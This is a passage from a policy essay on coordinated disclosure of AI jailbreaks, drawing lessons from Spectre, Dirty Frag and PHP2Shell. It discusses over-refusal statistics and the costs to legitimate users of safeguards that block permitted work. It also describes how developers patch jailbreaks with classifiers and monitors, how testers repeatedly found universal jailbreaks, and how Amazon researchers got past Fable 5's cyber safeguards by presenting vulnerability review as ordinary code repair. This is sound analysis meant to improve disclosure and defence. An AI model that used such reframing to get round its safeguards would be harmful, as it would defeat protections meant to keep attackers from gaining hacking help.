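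This would solve several problems that FLARE-AI leaves open. One organisation would know who had received the report and when the secrecy was due to end, and a developer that ignored reports would show up in the statistics. But a company that encourages outside testing will probably receive more reports than one that discourages it, so a simple count would make the more open company look worse.

AI companies have started to develop common scales for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating in November, modelled on the scoring system for software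 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's four criteria do not include the number of companies affected. They could even give a widespread jailbreak a lower score, because a jailbreak scores lower if other available tools offer the same help, and when one works on every company's model, each model may seem to add little. A clearinghouse would need to score separately how many companies a jailbreak affects.

Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-party case, and that doubt applies to this proposal too. Jailbreaks should be easier than Spectre in one respect, because a few developers run most of the leading hosted models and the clearinghouse would have far fewer companies to contact.

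The number of reports could still overwhelm the clearinghouse. Security researchers warned Longpre's team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a shared system, and suggested software that recognises similar reports as well as exact copies. Grading is harder to automate, because few people are qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help an attacker. If CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for ordinary software flaws, a new body would need substantial and lasting funding. The developers are the obvious source, but the clearinghouse would then depend on the companies whose delays it published.

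A central collection would also attract thieves. Moussouris made this point about Gold Eagle, asking why anyone would attack a thousand software projects separately when one database held all their unpatched flaws. For jailbreaks that produce weapons information, the clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting the harmful answers after grading them.

A smaller clearinghouse looks more workable. Dan Lorenc, head of the security firm Chainguard, did not expect people to take most software flaws to Gold Eagle first, but thought they might use it for those that needed national coordination. The same division would suit jailbreaks, with finders reporting most of them to the developer concerned and the clearinghouse taking only serious ones that affect several companies or that a developer has ignored.

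Even under that version, someone would have to decide which governments to tell, a decision that Intel and the other chip makers handled badly. If a jailbreak also worked on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, an American clearinghouse would have to choose between leaving out an affected company and sending it a working method for getting dangerous help from American models. Export-control law might forbid sending it. DeepSeek could not repair copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so warning it would achieve less than warning OpenAI, with the same risk of a leak. In a network of national coordinators like the one Manion suggested, each could deal with its own developers and government, but they would still have to trust one another with the jailbreak.

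## How long a disclosed flaw stays secret

Everyone who joins an embargo has to trust the others to keep the secret, and it may still get out before the planned date. Someone who knows about the flaw may leak it, a published fix may show outsiders what was wrong, or someone else may find the same flaw (rediscovery). All three happened to Spectre and Meltdown, though the public patches did the most to end the secrecy.

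### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose *n* people know a secret and each independently has the same chance *p* of leaking it. The chance that they all keep quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 2% for 20 people and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but it shows that a leak can be likely in a large group even when each member is very unlikely to leak.

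*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, a post on a security blog, points out that a report may pass through developers, security staff, managers, lawyers and executives, so a couple of dozen people may see it at one company. Four AI developers fixing the same jailbreak might then have about 100 insiders in total. If each insider has the same 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 10%. A hundred companies would have about 2,400 insiders and a 91% chance of a leak.

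The risk of a leak also depends on how long each person knows the secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given month, a leak is almost certain when 1,000 people know for seven months. If only 20 people know for most of that time and the other 980 are told a week before publication, the chance falls to about 30%. Manion's tiers of notification are based on this reasoning.

The formula assumes that people leak independently, which they don't. Colleagues share email systems, so one break-in can expose everything a company knows. For the same average *p*, this clustering makes a leak somewhat less likely than the formula predicts, but larger if it happens. Rumours make a leak more likely, because people who would have stayed silent start to talk once they think the secret is out. The value of *p* also differs greatly between an engineer who could lose a job and a researcher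 who wants credit for the discovery. Thousands of people reportedly kept the Spectre secret for six months. At 0.1% each, 3,000 people would have had only a 5% chance of keeping it that long, so either they were much more careful than in my example or they were lucky.

### Dirty Frag and the fix that gave the flaw away

In May 2026 an embargo on a pair of Linux flaws called Dirty Frag lasted about four hours instead of five days. The flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and they affected all the major Linux distributions. Hyunwoo Kim discovered them and reported them to the kernel's security team. Linux developers often put a fix into the public code without mentioning security and tell only a small group why it matters, hoping nobody else will notice it among the many other changes.

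Brad Spengler, a security researcher who watches the kernel's code, posted a link to the fix without comment. When he does this, the change usually repairs a vulnerability. A researcher who goes by _SiCk then worked out the flaw, wrote a working attack and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, _SiCk had no inside information. Kim declared the embargo broken and posted the details, including another working attack.

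The makers of Linux distributions heard about the Dirty Frag flaw on their private mailing list at 15:01 UTC on 7 May. The details appeared on the public oss-security list less than four hours later, at 18:59, according to records kept by Openwall, the security project that hosts both lists.

The private list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in public code. But Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* describes an exception for some Linux kernel flaws whose fixes don't look like security fixes. That exception depends on outsiders not realising that a fix is for a security flaw, and experienced researchers are good at spotting such fixes.

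A fix can be harder to interpret. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Katie Moussouris helped him bring together the many vendors that coordinated their patches. Moussouris (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell* that the patches took some skill to decipher, and that Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. The details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out, until a security company published them by accident.

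Thirteen days of secrecy would be harder to achieve now. Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP disclosure described below, said that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an attack much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

### Are flaws found by AI already public?

Researchers have long found the same flaws independently. At least six found the same Windows flaw in 2009, for example. But many people now search the same code with similar AI tools. Kuan-Ting Chen independently found one of the Dirty Frag flaws and reported it nine hours after Kim did.

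On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps coordinate vulnerability reports for open-source projects, asked the oss-security list whether shorter embargoes would help or whether there was no longer any point in having them. Stanley was receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI, and was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as publicly known, because the same tool will probably give an attacker a similar answer. Bachmeyer also advised against using a cloud AI service to write the patch for a secret flaw, since attackers would have good reason to break into it. In a later message, Bachmeyer quoted Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team, who had seen several independent groups using AI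 report the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

Willy Tarreau (2026), replying in the same discussion, had already switched to leaving unnecessary details out of the description of a fix, adding the fix to the public code and issuing a release. He thinks embargoes "now play against security", because users remain exposed while developers wait. His method resembles the one that failed with Dirty Frag a week later, but his users can install the new release immediately, whereas Linux users mostly had to wait for their distributions to package the fix.

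Alan Coopersmith (2026), a Solaris engineer at Oracle, wrote to the list in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers seemed to agree with Stanley.

The main defender of secrecy was an account in the name of a company, ROI AI. It argued that private reports let developers work to their own timetable and that public ones help attackers. It also said it had reported about a dozen flaws to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer suspected that the account's messages were AI-written marketing and pointed out that overloaded maintainers may no longer reply to duplicate reports.

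The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) makes a better case for secrecy. It calls coordinated disclosure the most important principle and warns that once the details are public, every attacker has them. Bachmeyer's rule of assuming that others know about a flaw obscures this danger, because a flaw that an attacker could find by running the right search is still safer than one with a working attack on a public website. But the rule helps developers set priorities, since a developer who follows it will not leave a report waiting for two months.

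### How long embargoes last

Project Zero's 90-day limit is still the best known in the industry. The private mailing list for Linux distributions allows embargoes of at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. In *Re: linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Openwall's founder, Solar Designer (2023), conceded that 14 days might be too short for the kind of processor flaws that had appeared since 2017, and was glad that hardly any of them had come to the list.

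Project Zero's limit starts when it first reports a flaw to the vendor, while the Linux list's limit starts when the distributions hear of it. For kernel flaws, the distributions should hear only after a fix exists, so a flaw can stay secret for months and still meet the list's 14-day limit.

The increase in reports has not shortened these embargoes much. According to Openwall, the list handled 44 reports from January to July 2025, with a median embargo of 7.0 days. It handled 91 in the same months of 2026, and the median for January to October 2026 was 6.7 days across 139 reports. The monthly median fell to 2.1 days in September and 5.0 in October, but those months had only 31 reports between them. Reporters in 2026 were still citing the list's 14-day maximum, so the people who want to abandon embargoes have not yet changed that rule.

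### The PHP disclosure of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The embargo had lasted 71 days and ended one day early.

PHP developers had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but knew of no practical attack and could not agree on a fix. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), on 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation blames the earlier delay partly on its security team's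 practice of deciding by consensus, and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

The fix then had to reach nearly everyone who distributes or hosts PHP. According to a PHP Foundation board member, close to 100 vendors worked under the embargo (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). They included web firewall companies, which prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

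On 16 October one of the researchers told the software security company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his team found the same problem that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. Moussouris concluded that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands".

The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October. PHP's developers brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. Calif then accidentally posted a video of its attack. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and that the foundation said this sped up other people's work on attacks.

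At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, Chainguard published software that included the fix, which it had received under the embargo. Lorenc said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that the usual guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, the foundation board member, replied that people had been probing servers without any confirmed success. They also disagreed about whether Chainguard had warned the group. Barnes sided with the foundation, arguing that probing can't be enough to end an embargo because someone is always probing.

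Amazon's evidence, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), complicates that argument. One of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, received an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, and more attempts came in the hours before the release. Amazon did not know how the first attacker learned of the flaw, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on real systems. Lorenc therefore had some reason to worry, but shipping early also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for theirs. The group would have had less to argue about if it had agreed beforehand what evidence would end the embargo. For comparison, the Linux list's written rules let members publish early only with the reporter's approval or after others have published substantially everything.

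PHP2Shell does not support treating every AI-found flaw as already public. At least three teams knew of the flaw by late August, but the earliest attack attempt Amazon reported came in mid-October. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began quickly once the fixes were out. Researchers later reported a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers. The weeks of secrecy were useful mainly because many vendors had defenses ready when the attacks came.

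### How long a jailbreak would stay secret

Jailbreaks should be easier to rediscover than most software flaws. Finding one takes an account and some persistence, but no access to the model's code. Government testers have found universal jailbreaks within hours, although these testers are unusually skilled. An attacker also doesn't need to find the disclosed jailbreak, because a different one that unlocks the same help is just as useful.

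An embargo on a jailbreak protects people less when other jailbreaks are easy to find. If testers can break a model in dozens of ways with little effort, keeping one method secret for 90 days mostly protects the developer from embarrassment. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a universal jailbreak of a model that has resisted months of expert testing.

A fix to a hosted model reveals less about the flaw than a software patch does, because outsiders can't study it. Attackers who already have the prompt will notice that it has stopped working and may try it on a competitor's model, but anyone else learns very little. Companies therefore don't need to coordinate when they release fixes, which is one of the worst difficulties of multi-party disclosure. OpenAI could block a jailbreak today without waiting for Google, and the embargo would need to cover only what the companies say about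 it. A fix to an open-weight model reveals more, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

The remaining risks are leaks and hints. A handful of AI developers would have far fewer insiders who could leak a jailbreak than the PHP group had. But Chainguard found the PHP flaws after hearing little more than the name of the software, which suggests that Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to let finders describe their work in general terms could give too much away. The danger would be greatest for other developers who had not heard about the jailbreak, or if the time limit expired before a fix was ready.

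All of this is inferred from software, because there is little evidence on rediscovery. The examples from Linux, Windows and PHP show that several people can find the same flaw within hours or weeks, but not how often this happens. To estimate the rate, researchers would also need to count the flaws that only one person reported, and they would still miss discoveries that attackers kept secret.

For jailbreaks, AI developers could supply some of the missing numbers. OpenAI already has to track who reported what and when, because its biology bounty favours whoever succeeds first. It could publish how many testers found essentially the same jailbreak, and how many days apart, without revealing any prompts.

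## How a jailbreak is fixed and who can check the fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and customers of a hosted model don't have to install anything. But the fix may cover only the reported method, and people outside the company have few ways to find out how much it covers.

### From a report to a fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes most of the steps in fixing a jailbreak.

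The developer first reproduces the jailbreak, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI checks whether the method works on several forbidden requests and, if it does, tries it on long hacking tasks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a method that an attacker has to reinvent for each exchange is much less dangerous than one that keeps working.

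The developer then collects many variations of the attack, because a classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn to recognise its wording and miss a paraphrase. The developer also needs harmless requests that look similar, or the classifier will block those too.

The developer can use the examples to change any of several layers of protection. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, the safety reasoner, reads those conversations and blocks answers that break OpenAI's policy. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor signals inside the model while it writes and pause the answer for a second check if the signals look dangerous. The developer can also retrain the model itself to refuse.

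Before deploying a change, the developer should measure how many attacks still succeed and how many harmless requests the safeguards now block by mistake. OpenAI measured attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking on, the model under attack solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

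OpenAI does not say how long each step took. Reproducing a clear report, adjusting a threshold or rewriting the safety reasoner's policy should each take hours. Collecting good examples and training a new classifier probably takes days, while retraining the model and repeating its safety tests more likely takes weeks. The dates in the card fit these estimates. Four private testing organisations started on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it had dealt with everything they found before it released the models on 9 July, so no fix took longer than 36 days.

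Some fixes may take much longer. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and the developer has no near-term way to block it.

Even a quick and accurate fix leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, and people can phrase a request for it in many other ways. Even when a few examples block a whole family of related prompts, an attacker can move to another family. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026 Britain's AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before release, and still expected that some would exist.

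### What AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's tests show that a fix for one jailbreak may offer little protection against the next. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. With the jailbreak, the model produced forbidden content for every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

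OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is some evidence of improvement, but it does not show whether the final version blocks the jailbreak AISI found.

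AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then improved the safeguards. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks, and they did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

The testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need longer, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer. FAR.AI failed to break the same model in its own tests, which suggests that access, skill and effort matter a great deal.

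By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks that AISI had reported. OpenAI does not say that AISI confirmed the last of these fixes, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. The repeated rounds of testing are stronger evidence than a single retest would have been, because they show that several rounds of fixes had not made universal jailbreaks hard for these testers to find.

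OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran old jailbreaks to check that they remained blocked (regression testing). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them succeeded. This result is more convincing than the earlier fall from 10% to zero, which concerned a single attack, because it also covers variations.

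OpenAI's searches for new jailbreak methods still found some that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private testing organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI lists no safeguard test of Astra by AISI, although AISI did study how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning. The published results therefore don't show whether the testers who broke the two earlier models' cyber safeguards could have broken Astra's. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna also refused more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

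### How long a flaw leaves people exposed

A useful measure of a repair is the exposure time after someone reports the flaw:

*exposure time = time until a fix exists + time until users have it*

| | Time until a fix exists | Time until users have it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | About seven months for the first patches | Weeks to years | Machines without the updates |
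| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Days or weeks | Close to zero | Nothing through that method, if the fix works |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Days or weeks for a new version | Never, for copies already downloaded | Every released copy |

The owner of a computer unpatched against Spectre was the person in danger and had a reason to install the update, but the person using a jailbroken model may be the attacker, who wants to avoid the fix. Attackers can't avoid it on a hosted model, because the developer's safeguards apply to their requests too. This is the main reason the second and third rows differ.

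A fix for a hosted model may not reach every user immediately. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work service still used the July versions. If a company fixes a jailbreak by retraining the model, users of the older version don't get the fix. The activation classifiers also need separate training for each model, so a fix for Sol does not automatically protect Terra.

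Short repair times can also give a false impression of safety if people keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose that reports of new universal jailbreaks arrive at random, on average once every *T* days, and that the developer always takes *F* days to fix one. At least one reported jailbreak will then still work for a fraction 1 − e^(−*F*/*T*) of the time. With one report a month and a week for each fix, that is about 21%. With one report a week and the same repair time, it is 63%. These numbers are illustrative and leave out jailbreaks that attackers find and never report.

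An attacker can keep using the old version of an open-weight model and can train it further to remove its refusals. So the developer has to do most of the safety work before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI examined this kind of filtering for open-weight models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily able to withstand further training.

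Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a hosted model is useful. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern continues, an attacker who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards may be able to download a model with similar abilities within a year. The fix still gives defenders those months to prepare, and the most advanced abilities remain behind the safeguards.

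### The price of a fix

Spectre patches slowed computers, and stricter safeguards make a model refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the wide "safety margin" it chose for Fable 5 blocks a large share of low-risk security work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find.

Tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards have measured the trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests of Astra, the model refused 82.9% of the prompts it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The share of dangerous requests that got through fell by about half, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. Astra still refused fewer high-risk prompts than the best models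 on this test, which refuse more than 90%.

Refusing even a few percent more of harmless requests matters because nearly all real requests are harmless. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous. At the rates in SecureBio's tests, out of every million requests, Astra would stop about 17 more dangerous ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The real number of extra refusals is probably lower, because everyday questions should be easier to recognise as safe than test prompts. Even 37,000 could be justified to keep someone from getting help with a pathogen, but it would be hard to justify for a narrow jailbreak that gives an attacker little they could not find elsewhere.

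The safeguards hinder people who do legitimate security work more than most users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed only 2.4% of tasks that required writing a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw was real. With the looser settings of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI deliberately restricts this work because a criminal could use the same demonstration. The company also warns in *Path to Astra* that its checks may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly when an agent has been running for a long time.

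Developers can make safeguards less disruptive to harmless requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an easy way to send a blocked request to a less capable model. Better training can also reduce both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, much as newer processors reduced the slowdown from protecting operating systems against Spectre. Across its wider safety tests, OpenAI found that the GPT-6 models handled harmful requests more safely and refused harmless ones less often. On OpenAI's own biology test, however, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

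A developer that reports only how many attacks it has stopped therefore leaves out how often its model refuses legitimate requests. It could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse.

### What outsiders can't see

Someone who installed a Spectre patch could check its version number, measure the slowdown and remove the patch if necessary. Researchers could study what it did, as Ulf Frisk did with the faulty Windows 7 patch.

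A customer of a hosted model has no patch to examine. The model may change without a new name, as it did with the August versions of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI told the versions apart by month of release. The safeguards have no public version number. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change as it learns from their use, but a customer can't look up which version screened a particular request.

Customers can detect one side effect of a fix, a rise in wrongful refusals, by regularly sending the same harmless requests. They can learn very little about whether the jailbreak still works, because testing it requires knowing the method and usually breaking the developer's usage rules.

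Customers of a hosted model can't delay a change to its safeguards. A hospital could test a Spectre patch on a spare machine before installing it widely, but a company that has built a product on a hosted model may suddenly find that the model refuses requests the product depends on. If every customer could postpone a safeguard update, though, attackers could too. Developers could instead give verified customers an early version to test, without letting them keep the old safeguards indefinitely.

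Keeping the fix secret prevents attackers from working back from it to the flaw, the way an outsider did with Dirty Frag. OpenAI likewise publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report, to leave out details that might help attackers.

Secrecy also hides mistakes from people who might have reported them. The faulty configuration that OpenAI gave AISI shows that a developer can make a simple error even when it knows experts are about to test the system. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the same error reached customers. If a similar error did, customers would have no patch to inspect and might learn of it only after someone had exploited it.

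### Ways to check without seeing the code

Retests by outsiders are the best substitute for inspection. The testers need the configuration customers will use, and they should try variations as well as the original prompt. Privileged access lets them look for weaknesses more efficiently than an attacker could, without the developer having to publish its safeguards. But AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, so a developer can decline a retest or release a model before one is finished. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's unfavourable results. A stronger arrangement would let the testers publish their own brief verdict on every fix, including "not verified" when they couldn't confirm it.

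Barton-Cooper and Gleave think their proposed clearinghouse, which would publish repair times for each model, could also give governments a basis for setting compulsory deadlines. The difficulty is deciding when a jailbreak counts as repaired. If it counts as soon as the reported prompt fails, a developer can achieve a short repair time by blocking that exact prompt, even if a paraphrase still works. The clearinghouse could also publish how long it took until an outside tester's variations stopped working. Some jailbreaks might never reach that point, which would be useful for the public to know.

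A change log would help with smaller updates. The GPT-5.6 card has one, and an addition dated 3 August describes tests with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists new system cards and later updates, such as those for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October 2026. These are good records of what OpenAI has published about its models, but they don't record each change to the safeguards. A safeguard log could give the date of each change, the models and subjects it affected, and its measured effect on wrongful refusals, without describing the jailbreak.

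Developers could also give each combination of model and safeguards a public version number and attach it to every answer. AISI could then state which version it had tested, and customers could see whether they were using that version. Attackers would learn that something had changed, but they learn that anyway when their prompts stop working. Customers would still have to trust the developer to report the number honestly, unless an outside auditor had enough access to compare the tested version with the one on the servers.

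## When the reported flaw is something the model is meant to do

In June 2026, a dispute over one reported jailbreak left all users of Anthropic's Fable 5 without access for nearly three weeks. The jailbreak got the model to find and repair bugs in code, which is one of the main reasons people pay for such a model. Anthropic, the US government and outside experts disagreed about whether the jailbreak needed fixing and had no common scale for judging its severity.

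### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials had not objected.

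Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but Kahn (2026), in Fortune, noted that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why it had run the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

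Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, its chief executive, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. By their account, the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. In Axios' version, Amazon acted more deliberately, calling officials on Thursday night to share a report of a national security threat, and at least five other companies also called between then and Friday morning. Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak.

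The accounts differ most about Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. without warning, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Nobody disputes that Anthropic considered the bypass minor and left the models running past that deadline.

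The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national without the government's approval. The ban applied even inside the United States and covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

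Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a good reason to act quickly, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

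The government's role here was almost the reverse of its role in Spectre. The chip makers had seven months to work in 2017 and told no government agency. In 2026, officials knew about the bypass within two days of the model's release and gave the developer a few hours. CERT/CC's process puts validation before any remedy, but Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together mostly after the model was offline.

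Officials also had the option of a shutdown, because Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model in an evening. Nobody could have recalled the world's processors in response to Spectre. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, a temporary shutdown would have protected people faster than any patch. But the shutdown also took the model away from everyone using it legitimately, including people repairing their own software.

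Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the order would discourage developers from being open with the government. Researchers who find flaws may also hesitate to report them to anyone if they expect a ban to follow.

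### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon did not publish its report, but Anthropic showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new programs in which they had planted faults. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced fixes when the researchers presented the job as ordinary code repair. With some manual work, they turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

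The government was reasonably concerned that an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use the repairs to learn how to break in, since a model must find a vulnerability before it can repair it. Officials were also considering the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

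In describing the report, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. The two accounts may refer to the same thing, because an obvious way to test a repair is to try to exploit the vulnerability it was meant to fix. An attacker could also use a defender's test script as a starting point.

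Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models (Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, only routine defensive work that its safeguards block out of caution.

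An open letter asking the government to lift the controls made a similar argument. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos of Corridor organised the letter, which described the Mythos models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. More than 100 security specialists supported it, but most had not seen Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of what the bypass could do.

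Anthropic's tests address part of the government's concern by showing that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was also available from other models, including one from a Chinese company that American export controls cannot reach. But known and planted faults can be fairly easy to find, and a test that weaker models pass doesn't measure how much further the strongest model would have gone. If Fable 5 accepted a request to repair much harder code, it might have used abilities that the other models lack. Anthropic has not described testing that directly, and few outsiders could test it without the report.

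Moussouris also made a broader argument that does not depend on how hard the test was. She wrote that the requests worked because they were defensive. People who maintain software need a model to find the faults in a file, repair them, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt to remove it would make the model worse at repairing code and checking patches. She also expected many other models, including foreign and open-weight ones, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, so the controls would hinder defenders without stopping attackers.

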